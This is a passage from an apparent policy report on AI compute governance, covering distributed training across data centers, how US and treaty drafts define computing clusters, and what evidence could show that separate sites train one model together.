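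Nobody has built such a network, and the calculation leaves out much of the difficulty. Epoch AI assumed that engineers could already coordinate hundreds of thousands of chips within each site. More links would mean more failures, and a company would need permits to lay fiber across many states. The power plants might not agree to supply so much electricity. The study was too strict in assuming that the company would use every chip for the kind of training that needs the most communication.

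Epoch AI expected companies to choose one large campus whenever they could get the power. They might not get it, because utilities take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts and are reluctant to build for a single customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI forecast that companies would use single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and several sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each once they needed more than 10 gigawatts in total.

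All 23 data centers in the study would have to report under a threshold based on single facilities. The smallest, at about 300 megawatts, would have a capacity of about 2.7 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, nearly three times the threshold in the 2024 US proposal. But unless the authority added the sites together, it would miss that they form one project that could train a far larger model than any of them could alone.

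### Letting each site work alone for longer

A company can also reduce the traffic by exchanging data less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps. The sites then calculate how much each parameter has changed since the last exchange and average those changes. They treat the average as a gradient and apply it to the shared model with momentum, so part of each earlier change carries over into the next. This worked much better than averaging the parameters.

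The experiments were small, using models of 60 million to 400 million parameters on at most eight chips, according to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the researchers let each copy of the model train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. Exchanging data once every 500 steps instead of after every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 500.

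DiLoCo still sends all its data in one burst. In the example with 100 steps between exchanges, sending 16 terabits over a link of 5 gigabits per second would take about 50 minutes, the same time as the 100 steps. If the chips had to wait for the transfer, they would be idle half the time. In 2025, Google researchers introduced Streaming DiLoCo, which divides the model into parts and exchanges each part at a different time while the chips go on training. Each update then arrives a few steps late, but the researchers found that this made little difference to quality as long as the delay was short. They also rounded the numbers they sent to 4 bits. Together, these changes cut the required link speed by a factor of about 100 compared with ordinary data parallelism.

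In both versions, a site that breaks down still delays the others. A Google team led by Arthur Douillard, Keith Rush, Yani Donchev and Zachary Charles removed that problem in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each site sends its changes to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and sends back the result. A site that falls behind or breaks down catches up later.

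The team trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), using eight separate groups of chips. It averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, while the same model with ordinary training averaged 70.1 and 58.7. These differences are too small to be meaningful. To measure speed, the team trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as it did with all the chips in one data center, while ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team calls the comparison with ordinary training somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would have reserved faster links.

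The same method is useful inside a single building. The team simulated a run on 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed every 26 seconds on average. The chips spent 58% of their time on useful work with ordinary training, even when the system could continue without the broken ones, and 88% with eight decoupled groups. Companies therefore have a reason to adopt these methods even if they train at a single site, and once their software works this way, spreading a run over several sites takes much less extra effort.

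### What the savings cost in quality

Training more copies, or letting them train alone for longer, produces a worse model for the same amount of computing. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that DiLoCo can outperform ordinary training with a few copies, but performs worse as developers add copies or steps between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates from the research that a developer who goes from one copy to eight needs 1.5 times as much computing to reach the same result. If the trend continued, 10,000 copies would need six times as much.

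Part of the reason is that the changes from different copies are almost at right angles to one another, as Google's Decoupled DiLoCo paper found. When M changes of equal length are at right angles, their average is only 1/√M as long, so with 16 copies the shared model moves about a quarter as far as each copy did. The paper's solution is to average the lengths and the directions separately, then multiply the two results. On a model with 2 billion parameters and 16 copies, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5, and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

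Google found a smaller quality penalty than Epoch AI estimated, which may be because the penalty shrinks with longer training. With eight copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, Decoupled DiLoCo was slightly behind ordinary training after 26 billion tokens and slightly ahead after 1.3 trillion. If this holds for models with trillions of parameters, a company could spread a run over eight sites with almost no loss of quality. But that is a large extrapolation, because the largest model in the team's quality comparisons had 9 billion parameters and frontier models are probably hundreds of times larger.

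Data compression also has a limit. In Google's tests, rounding to 4 bits instead of 16 raised the model's error by only 0.09%, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

Even with these limits, the bandwidth savings are large enough to be a problem for any legal definition that counts chips together only above a certain network speed. For a model with 5 billion parameters and one-second training steps, the Google team calculated that eight data centers would need links of 183 gigabits per second to keep their chips busy 90% of the time with ordinary training. With Decoupled DiLoCo, they would need 3 gigabits per second, or 0.75 with 4-bit rounding.

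Some kinds of training need even less communication. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempted answers, software scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Sites that only write answers receive an updated copy of the model now and then and send back text, without exchanging gradients. For INTELLECT-2, the startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines around the world to improve a model with 32 billion parameters, and writing the answers took four times as much computing as the training. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the finished model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, though it was unclear whether spreading out the work caused this. Frontier developers now use much of their computing power for this kind of work, so sites with ordinary connections can contribute to a frontier model.

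### Training over the internet

The largest completed run with these methods whose details are public is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that its developers trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that up to 20 participants at a time, and at least 70 over the whole run, contributed chips over ordinary internet connections. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging data, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The developers reduced the data in each exchange by a factor of more than 146 by sending only the largest changes, rounded to 2 bits, and they saved the rest to add to later exchanges. This approach let them use rounding that failed in Google's tests.

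Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on nearly twice as much text in ordinary data centers. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored lower, 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, since the models differ in their training text, among other things. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it is impressive for a volunteer project, but Covenant-72B is still far from the frontier.

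Others have worked with larger models. 0G, a company that builds decentralized AI systems, reports a model size of 107 billion parameters for its 2025 DiLoCoX method. Cruz's *Orion-100B*, from mid-2026, describes a model with 100 billion parameters that the company Macrocosmos trained across five US data centers. Macrocosmos divided the model among the sites, so no chip had to hold a full copy. This normally requires far too much traffic, but the company compressed the partial results to a sixty-fourth of their size, and training ran about 65% as fast as it would have in one data center. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost, so it tested the system but did not produce a useful model.

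Pluralis also divided its model among participants, and no participant ever held the whole model. Over 40 days, 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Avraham and colleagues report 63% of the efficiency of a conventional data center. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run.

A common rule of thumb is that a training run takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the number of parameters alone is a poor measure of a run's size.

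| Run | Spread over | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Up to 20 participants at a time | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 participants | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 5 data centers | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 |
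| Google's 5-billion-parameter test (2026) | 8 groups of chips | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 |

Training Covenant-72B took about 1/200 of the 10^26 operations at which the 2024 US proposal would have required a report on a model. The run had at least 160 chips when all 20 participant places were full, so it would have been far below the proposal's cluster threshold even if all participants' chips were counted together.

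### Whether volunteers could reach the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that slow connections were unlikely to be the main obstacle to scaling up training over the internet, because developers had not yet combined most of the available methods for reducing traffic. It expected developers to have much more trouble finding enough chips.

Volunteer projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against about five-fold for the largest models, but the biggest projects were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest models. At those rates they would need roughly five and a half years to catch up, and Epoch AI doubted that they could keep up the pace for that long. It used two earlier projects to judge how many chips volunteers might gather. The first, Folding@home, simulates proteins and reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak in 2020, enough for a training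 run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The second, Bitcoin, runs on computers worth about $30 billion. The same money would pay for a gigawatt AI site, enough for a run of about 3 × 10^27 operations.

These are loose comparisons. Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins is a very different kind of computing from training a model, so the Folding@home figure is probably too generous. Bitcoin pays its participants, and no AI project has yet found a way to pay for computing on a similar scale. Epoch AI's estimate of the room for growth is therefore very wide, from 30 to 3,000 times.

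Volunteers could reach a fixed threshold without catching up with the frontier. If their training runs grew 20-fold a year from the size of Covenant-72B, they would reach 10^26 operations around the start of 2028. There are two reasons to expect it to take longer. Covenant-72B did not exceed the range Epoch AI had already recorded for volunteer runs in 2025, so growth may have slowed. And a project as large as Folding@home would reach only a fifth of the threshold in 100 days, so volunteers would need either to train for much longer or to attract money on a scale closer to Bitcoin's.

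## Counting capacity that is connected by a network

Chips can train one model together only if a network joins them. A rule could therefore count whatever a network joins and ignore site boundaries, land ownership and distance. It would treat two connected campuses in different states the same as two connected halls on one campus. But the internet joins nearly every computer in the world, so drafters have to say which connections count, and so far they have mostly done this by setting a minimum speed.

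### How drafters have defined a cluster

President Biden's 2023 executive order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Biden left the technical definition to the Commerce Department and supplied an interim one. It covered machines that were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were "transitively" connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and together had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Two neighboring data centers of 60,000 H100s each would therefore have counted as two clusters, each below the threshold, however fast the cable between them.

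The order also required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, wherever the training took place. A model trained above that threshold across several sites would therefore have been reportable even if none of the sites was reportable as a cluster. A narrower passage about foreign customers of American cloud companies covered a training run only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster in a single data center, so a foreign customer's run across two data centers would not have qualified.

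California legislators dropped the single-building condition in their 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, but kept the order's figures of 100 Gbit/s and 10^20 operations per second. Harned pointed out at the time that several linked data centers could meet the bill's definition together. The cluster also had to be one that "can be used for training artificial intelligence", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The governor vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

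BIS, the Commerce Department bureau behind the chip export rules, made the same change in its proposed rule of September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It dropped the single-building requirement, raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s, kept "transitively connected" and covered clusters that a company planned to acquire or develop within six months. BIS gave no reason for dropping the building requirement or raising the speed threshold.

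The wording of the 2024 proposal is also inconsistent. In its request for comments, BIS described machines connected by "networking", but the rule itself uses "data center networking". A private fiber line between two campuses is clearly networking, and it might also be data center networking if the phrase means the kind of equipment data centers use. If the phrase means networking inside a data center, it brings back most of the condition that BIS had just removed.

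BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds at the time. It planned to send each of them questions, and the topics it listed were how the company trained its models, who held them, and how it had tested them. BIS could have asked about other things, but none of the listed topics covered which sites a network connected. An authority that counts capacity by network needs that information to check a company's total.

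The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers far more. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Their draft covers chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition has no minimum network speed.

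| Definition | Size | Must the chips share a building? | Link speed | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | 10^20 operations per second | Yes | Over 100 Gbit/s | Covers acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^20 operations per second | No | Over 100 Gbit/s | Cluster must be usable for training AI |
| 2024 proposal | Over 10^20 operations per second | No | Over 300 Gbit/s | Covers plans for the next six months |
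| 2025 draft treaty | Over 16 H100-equivalents, about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second | No, but sharing a place is enough | Over 25 Gbit/s in total | Covers chips that work together at any speed |

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s to fit their limits on training. Governments would monitor any training run above 10^22 operations and ban any above 10^24. If 16 H100s run at half their peak 8-bit speed, they perform:

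16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At that rate they need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. The speed of 25 Gbit/s is meant to keep ordinary people from falling under the treaty by accident, because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers.

The draft covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, which, read literally, includes chips that aren't connected to each other. Scher and colleagues clearly meant connected chips, since their commentary refers to "sets of interconnected chips". They also leave "physically co-located" undefined. One of their examples is three servers in the same building, which doesn't settle whether two halls on one campus are co-located.

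### Transitive connection

Two machines are "transitively connected" if a chain of links joins them, even without a direct link. Suppose a company has three sites, A, B and C, with 40,000 H100s each. A 400 Gbit/s line joins A to B and another joins B to C, but no line joins A to C. Under the 2024 proposal, A and C are connected through B, so all three sites form one cluster of 120,000 chips, above the threshold of 101,000.

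A definition based on networks needs the word "transitively" or something like it. Without it, a lawyer could argue that only directly linked sites count together. A and B would total 80,000 chips, B and C would also total 80,000, and the company would not have to report. The same argument would divide an ordinary data center into separately counted parts, because most of its servers connect through switches, not directly to one another.

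An authority could apply the definition by drawing a map with a point for every machine and a line for every link faster than the minimum speed. Each group of points connected by lines, directly or through other points, is a cluster (a "connected component" in mathematics), and the authority adds up the capacity inside it. If the link from B to C carried only 200 Gbit/s, it would fall below the 300 Gbit/s minimum and be left off the map, so the company would have one cluster of 80,000 chips and another of 40,000.

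The American definitions don't specify whether to measure the speed of one cable, of all the cables attached to one machine, or of all the connections between two sites. Ten cables of 100 Gbit/s carry as much data as one cable of 1,000 Gbit/s, so the total between two sites is the best guide to whether they can train a model together. Scher and colleagues use the sum of bandwidth between separate machines, but they don't say whether to calculate it for each site or for the whole network. If it covers the whole network, enough sites with household connections would exceed 25 Gbit/s.

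Connecting existing networks can also raise the count without any new chips. A company that joins two separate networks of 60,000 H100s has a cluster of 120,000. The 2024 proposal covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. Joining two networks probably counts as developing one, but a company could reasonably have thought otherwise. A rule that counts by network should list new links between networks, as well as new buildings, as events that require notice.

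Chains can also run through several companies. Cloud providers link their networks to one another and to large customers, and some of these links are very fast. If every fast link counted, the result would be one enormous cluster with many owners, none of whom could state its total capacity. The American definitions dealt with this indirectly, by placing the duty to report on whoever acquired, developed or possessed the cluster. A clearer rule would end the chain where common control ends and count rented capacity toward both the tenant and the owner.

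### Chained explosions in a 1976 treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote a chain rule of this kind into a treaty about nuclear explosives for civil engineering, such as digging canals. They had already agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons and didn't want civil projects to become a way around that limit, so they had to decide when several explosions counted as one.

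Under the *PNE Treaty* (1976), which covers peaceful nuclear explosions, two or more explosions form a group if no more than five seconds pass between one and the next. Straight lines between pairs of explosion points must also connect all the points, with no line longer than 40 kilometers.

Under both conditions, two explosions can be linked through others between them. Suppose engineers set off three 60-kiloton explosions in a row, 35 kilometers and four seconds apart. The first and third are 70 kilometers and eight seconds apart, but they belong to one 180-kiloton group because the middle explosion connects them. The treaty sets no maximum length for the chain, so ten explosions in a line could span 360 kilometers.

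The two countries used a fixed window for weapons tests. Several explosions count as one test only if they all take place inside a circle two kilometers across and within a tenth of a second. Unlike a chain, a fixed window can't grow as the parties add explosions. A chain suits a canal, which is long and thin, and would also suit data centers built along a fiber route.

The total planned yield of a group of explosions determined each government's obligations to the other. If the total was above 100 kilotons, the government had to give notice at least 180 days before workers began placing the explosives, and otherwise at least 90 days before. For totals above 50 kilotons, it also had to give the yield of each explosive, its position relative to the others to within 100 meters, and the planned intervals between explosions to within a tenth of a second. A change of plan that required more extensive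 verification could delay the explosion by 90 days.

The treaty allowed groups of explosions with a total yield above 150 kilotons, up to 1.5 megatons, if the other side could identify each explosion and measure its yield. An AI rule could similarly count linked sites together at first, then treat them separately if the company lets the authority check what each one does. The notice could list every site with its capacity and its links to the others, much as the 1976 notices listed every explosive.

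The comparison is limited because seismometers in other countries can record when and roughly where an explosion happened, but nobody can measure the speed of a private cable from outside. The treaty also provides little experience to draw on, because it entered into force only in December 1990, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last peaceful explosion in 1988.

### Why a minimum speed counts too little

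The trillion-parameter model in the previous section needed a link of about 530 Gbit/s if two sites exchanged data at every step, and about 5 Gbit/s if they exchanged it every 100 steps. Under SB 1047 or the 2024 proposal, the two sites would count as one cluster with the faster link and two clusters with the slower one, though they would be training the same model on the same number of chips. The 2023 order would have counted them as two clusters in both cases, because they don't share a building.

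A minimum speed applies to what a link can carry, so a company's campuses count as one cluster if fast fiber connects them, even if the training software sends very little data. Microsoft's planned network, at up to 400 terabits per second, is far above any minimum that drafters have proposed. A minimum speed misses sites with only slow links between them, such as capacity rented from different providers or the computers in a volunteer project.

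Network speed limits are nevertheless becoming less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that restrictions on chip networking are "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now be done with a hundredth of the bandwidth. Their warning was about hardware controls, but the same change weakens a legal definition that depends on fast links.

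The same review describes a more radical objection from a writer named Mueller, who holds that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total government control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. The review calls this the strongest skeptical position in the literature. Mueller's objection is a serious argument against licensing or banning computing capacity, but a weaker one against a duty to notify, since an authority can learn where the large sites are without controlling the networks between them. But it does count against a notice rule that relies only on network speed to treat sites as connected.

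### Why a minimum speed counts too much

Fast networking is no longer a sign of frontier AI. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) describes Galaxy, a machine with 32 low-cost Tenstorrent chips at a list price of about $5,000 per chip. Every chip has at least eight cabled 400 Gbit/s ports, and a single port is faster than the minimum in the 2024 proposal.

Small research projects have such networks too. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian system for scholars in fields such as history and literature. It has 20 AI chips in Graz and six in Krems, with 400 Gbit/s networking in Graz and a high-speed line between the two cities. This system is too small to require reporting under the American definitions, but the speed condition barely distinguishes it from a frontier cluster.

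The speed condition can make all of a cloud provider's sites count as one cluster. Suppose a provider has 30 sites around a country, each with 10,000 H100s, connected by its own 400 Gbit/s lines. Under the 2024 proposal, these sites form a single cluster of 300,000 H100s, three times the threshold, even though thousands of unrelated customers use it. Whenever the provider adds a few hundred chips at any site, it is arguably developing a cluster above the threshold and would have to report that in its next quarterly notice.

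This count is partly right, because the provider could in principle move its customers elsewhere and use all the chips for one model. But an authority could reach the same total by adding up everything the provider owns, and it is easier to find out who owns 30 sites than how fast the lines between them are. For big providers, the network test therefore adds work without changing the total much. It is more useful where a developer uses linked sites that belong to different companies, since a count by owner would count those sites separately.

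Raising the minimum network speed would leave out more ordinary cloud networks but also more multi-site training, so no single speed solves both problems. BIS tripled the minimum in 2024, and a year later Scher and colleagues proposed one-twelfth of BIS's figure. Their aims differed: BIS expected at most 15 companies to report, while Scher and colleagues wanted to cover every cluster that could matter without including people's homes.

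### Capability, actual use and intended use

Drafters can also ask what the network is for. The definitions so far contain three different tests, sometimes within one document.

A capability test is based on what the machines could do together. Examples are the 2023 order's "theoretical maximum" and SB 1047's condition that a cluster can be used for training. The authority needs only facts about hardware, many of which it can get from plans and purchase contracts before the site opens. But under this test, a cloud provider's 30 sites count as a single project.

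A test of actual use depends on whether the machines are working on the same task. The 2023 order used such a test in its passage on foreign customers, which applied only to a model trained on a qualifying cluster. The BIS rule of November 2026 comes close with its "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work among themselves. The test is accurate and counts slow and fast links alike. It works poorly for advance notice because nobody can use a data center before it is built. The result can also change from week to week as a company moves jobs between its sites.

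A test of intended use can apply before construction. An early version of California's bill *SB 1047* (2024) would have required the operator of a cluster to assess whether a prospective customer "intends to utilize the computing cluster to deploy a covered model". A cloud company can ask its customers this, but it has to rely largely on their answers. A data center developer may not know what its future tenant intends, or even who the tenant will be. A company's honest intentions can also change after it has filed.

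The table applies the three tests to a company with two campuses of 60,000 H100s each, using 300 Gbit/s as the minimum speed for capability.

| Situation | Capability | Actual use | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast link, separate customers at each campus | 120,000 | 60,000 and 60,000 | 60,000 and 60,000 |
| Fast link, one model trained at both | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Slow link, one model trained at both | 60,000 and 60,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
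| No link yet, joint training planned for next year | 60,000 and 60,000 | 60,000 and 60,000 | 120,000 |

Counting by intended use is the only method that gives the right answer in all four situations, but it is also the hardest to check. In the last row, the company's plan may exist only in internal documents. Counting by capability is wrong in three of the four rows if the goal is to know which chips will train one model, but an authority that cares about what a company could do on short notice might accept 120,000 as the correct answer in the first row. Whether it should depends on the purpose of the notice. That total would be useful to a treaty partner worried about a sudden change of plans, but of little use to a government that wants to know about large training runs, because it includes unrelated customers.

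The third condition in Scher and colleagues' draft falls between these tests. "Networked to perform workloads together" could describe what the chips are doing now or the reason someone connected them. It is also very broad. If a company runs a chatbot from 20 sites and sends each question to the least busy one, the sites are arguably performing a workload together. This matters little at a limit of 16 H100s, because most of those sites would exceed it on their own. A rule with a threshold of 101,000 would need to replace "workloads" with "training", or perhaps with training and closely related work such as generating answers for reinforcement learning.

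### An added limit on chip memory

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) modeled training across many small sites and found that linked clusters below the draft treaty's limit could still train large models, at extra cost. MIRI, where Rahman works, had already responded to the research by revising its definition in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary published in April, before the full study came out in May.

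The revised definition covers any cluster whose computing capacity or chip memory is greater than that of 16 H100s. An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so the new limit is:

16 × 80 GB = 1,280 GB

The draft already covered small sites that trained a model together, because its third condition applies at any speed. According to MIRI, the difficulty is enforcement. If inspectors found a small undeclared cluster, its owner could deny that it belonged to a larger one, and the inspectors might be unable to prove otherwise. A memory limit avoids some of this dispute, because an inspector can add up the memory at one site without knowing about any other.

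Memory matters because the chips working on a copy of a model have to hold its parameters and other data they need for training. Chips with similar speeds can have very different amounts of memory, so a limit on speed alone doesn't limit the size of the model. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged memory less important than operations per second. That is fair for one large data center, which has plenty of memory in total, but less sound for a small site that has to hold a large model.

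MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and would require five times as many sites. It expects such a project to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, so many people would have the chance to report it. MIRI describes the change as closing the loophole, but by its own figures evasion would still be possible.

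The model behind these estimates extrapolates well beyond the evidence. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies of the model training in parallel. He extended them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to as many as 250 times the number of copies. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, had roughly a tenth of the parameters and a hundredth of the computing of the projects he considers feasible.

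Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures quite uncertain above 10^26 operations. He converts lost quality into wasted computing with a formula that other researchers fitted to models of up to 280 billion parameters. Larger models may not follow it, so his figures could be too high or too low. MIRI's fivefold increase in sites seems more solid than its cost estimate, because the increase follows mainly from how many chips the limit allows at each site.

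The memory limit also burdens people with no interest in evasion. The Austrian humanities system has twelve H200 chips in Graz, each with 141 GB, or 1,692 GB in total. They have less computing capacity than 16 H100s but far exceed the new memory limit, so the scholars would have to register their cluster and accept monitoring. Ten such chips would be enough to exceed the limit. Newer chips tend to have more memory, so a limit fixed in gigabytes will cover smaller and smaller groups of them unless someone raises it.

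The definition uses the term "accelerator memory", but MIRI's explanation refers to "high-bandwidth memory", a particular type that many advanced AI chips use. The broader term is safer because some AI chips use other types. A treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It still has the definition without any memory limit, so two versions are in circulation.

A memory limit would do much less for a notification threshold of 101,000 H100s. A site with 90,000 H100s has 7.2 million GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 GB at 16 bits, and several times that during training. A company would therefore have enough memory to train one model across ten such sites, each still below the threshold. An authority with a high threshold would have to find out that the ten sites belong together.

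## Finding out that separate sites belong together

To count ten campuses of 90,000 H100s each as one project, an authority may have to show that one company controls them, that a fast network connects them, or that they are used to train the same model. It could have complete information about each campus separately and still be unable to show any of these things.

The table lists which of these links each kind of evidence can usually show, and whether an authority could have it before construction starts.

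| Evidence | Before construction? | Same company? | Fast network? | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building permits | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Power contracts | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Satellite images | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Company and financing records | Often | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Fiber orders | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Chip sales records | Rarely | Often | No | No |
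| Cloud providers' customer records | Rarely | Often, for tenants | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Whistleblowers | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On-site inspection | No | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |

Early evidence mostly shows who is building the sites. Evidence that the sites are training a model together tends to come after the chips are running, which is too late for a rule meant to give notice before construction.

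### Permits, power contracts and satellite images

A permit application gives an address, an applicant and often the number of planned buildings. American data centers normally need an air permit for their backup generators, and the file can include blueprints but does not describe what the chips will compute. If the same name appears on applications in two counties, the authority has good evidence of a common owner. But the name may belong to a company that exists only to finance one project, and local governments differ widely in what they publish.

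Utilities know how much power a site will get, and when. In May 2025 the Memphis utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts for its Colossus data center and had asked for 150 more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A satellite image from that October supported the figure, because the substation for the extra supply was about the same size as an existing 150-megawatt one. This is good evidence about one site, but it links two sites only if the same customer signed for both. A large, steady load also may not be an AI data center. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines have the same flat demand, and that US officials have identified 137 of them, some as large as 500 megawatts.

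Satellite images show cooling equipment, generators and substations, and are good for spotting when a company starts to build. Aerial photographs can also reveal that a site doesn't match its permits. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. After complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones.

Images occasionally reveal an owner too. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county and recognized the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. This would work less well for a developer that uses one design for several customers. For xAI's Colossus 2, which gets power from turbines in another state, TechSpot reported that the researchers combined images of the connected turbines with Elon Musk's public statements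 about the chips. The images alone would have shown a power plant and a data center several miles apart.

Satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Cables, contracts and training runs are even harder to see by satellite.

### How far Epoch AI gets with public sources

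Epoch AI's database is the best public test of how much an outsider can learn. It began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, and a year later it covered 96, with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that this was 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate.

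The researchers find candidate sites through news reports, company announcements, images and earlier research. They then look for permits and buy satellite images, and estimate power from the cooling equipment they can see:

power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for the heat from lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. Three gallons per minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts, so the permit implies:

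144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

Other cases are harder. For a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, the same method gave 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. At Abilene, six sources put each building at between 139 and 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147.

Their estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site they put at 100,000 H100-equivalents probably has between 71,000 and 140,000. A mistake about which sites belong together can cause a larger error, and better images would not prevent it. If three sites have 40,000 each, wrongly leaving one out of the project cuts the total from 120,000 to 80,000, a factor of 1.5, and the project no longer appears to have a duty to report.

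Epoch AI's database of data centers isn't meant to show which sites work together. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them. It says it often doesn't know who uses a site, because AI companies and cloud providers keep many of their rental deals secret. An authority could use the database to find sites and their rough sizes, but would still have to ask which of them work together.

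### The size at which sites become hard to see

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for satellite detection at 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because of the cooling equipment. Above 5 to 10 megawatts it becomes economical to install cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a data center can use the same chillers as a hospital or a hotel. At 100 H100-equivalents, ordinary commercial air conditioning is enough, and nothing on the outside distinguishes the building.

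The evidence for this limit is thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say that nobody can rule out undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government is determined to keep them secret.

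Recognizing a data center in an image is easier than locating it in the first place. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that commercial images are poorly suited to discovering sites, and its study concentrates on those of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing capacity. A project exactly at the 101,000 threshold needs about 150 megawatts. If its owner split it into three equal sites, each would need about 50 megawatts, and public researchers could easily miss one or more.

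### Financing records, fiber orders and cloud records

A lease, loan agreement or investor report may identify one company as the tenant of several campuses, which a photograph can't do. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest financial audits that check whether an organization's cash flows add up. Such an audit could reveal that a company is paying for 300 megawatts of equipment but declaring only 100.

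Announcements are weaker evidence than accounts. In October 2024 the developer Khazna said that its 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would be running by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025, it said the steel structures were complete, although an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations. By then the company expected to complete the first phase in December 2026. An authority that relied on the original announcement would have expected the data center to be running more than a year too early.

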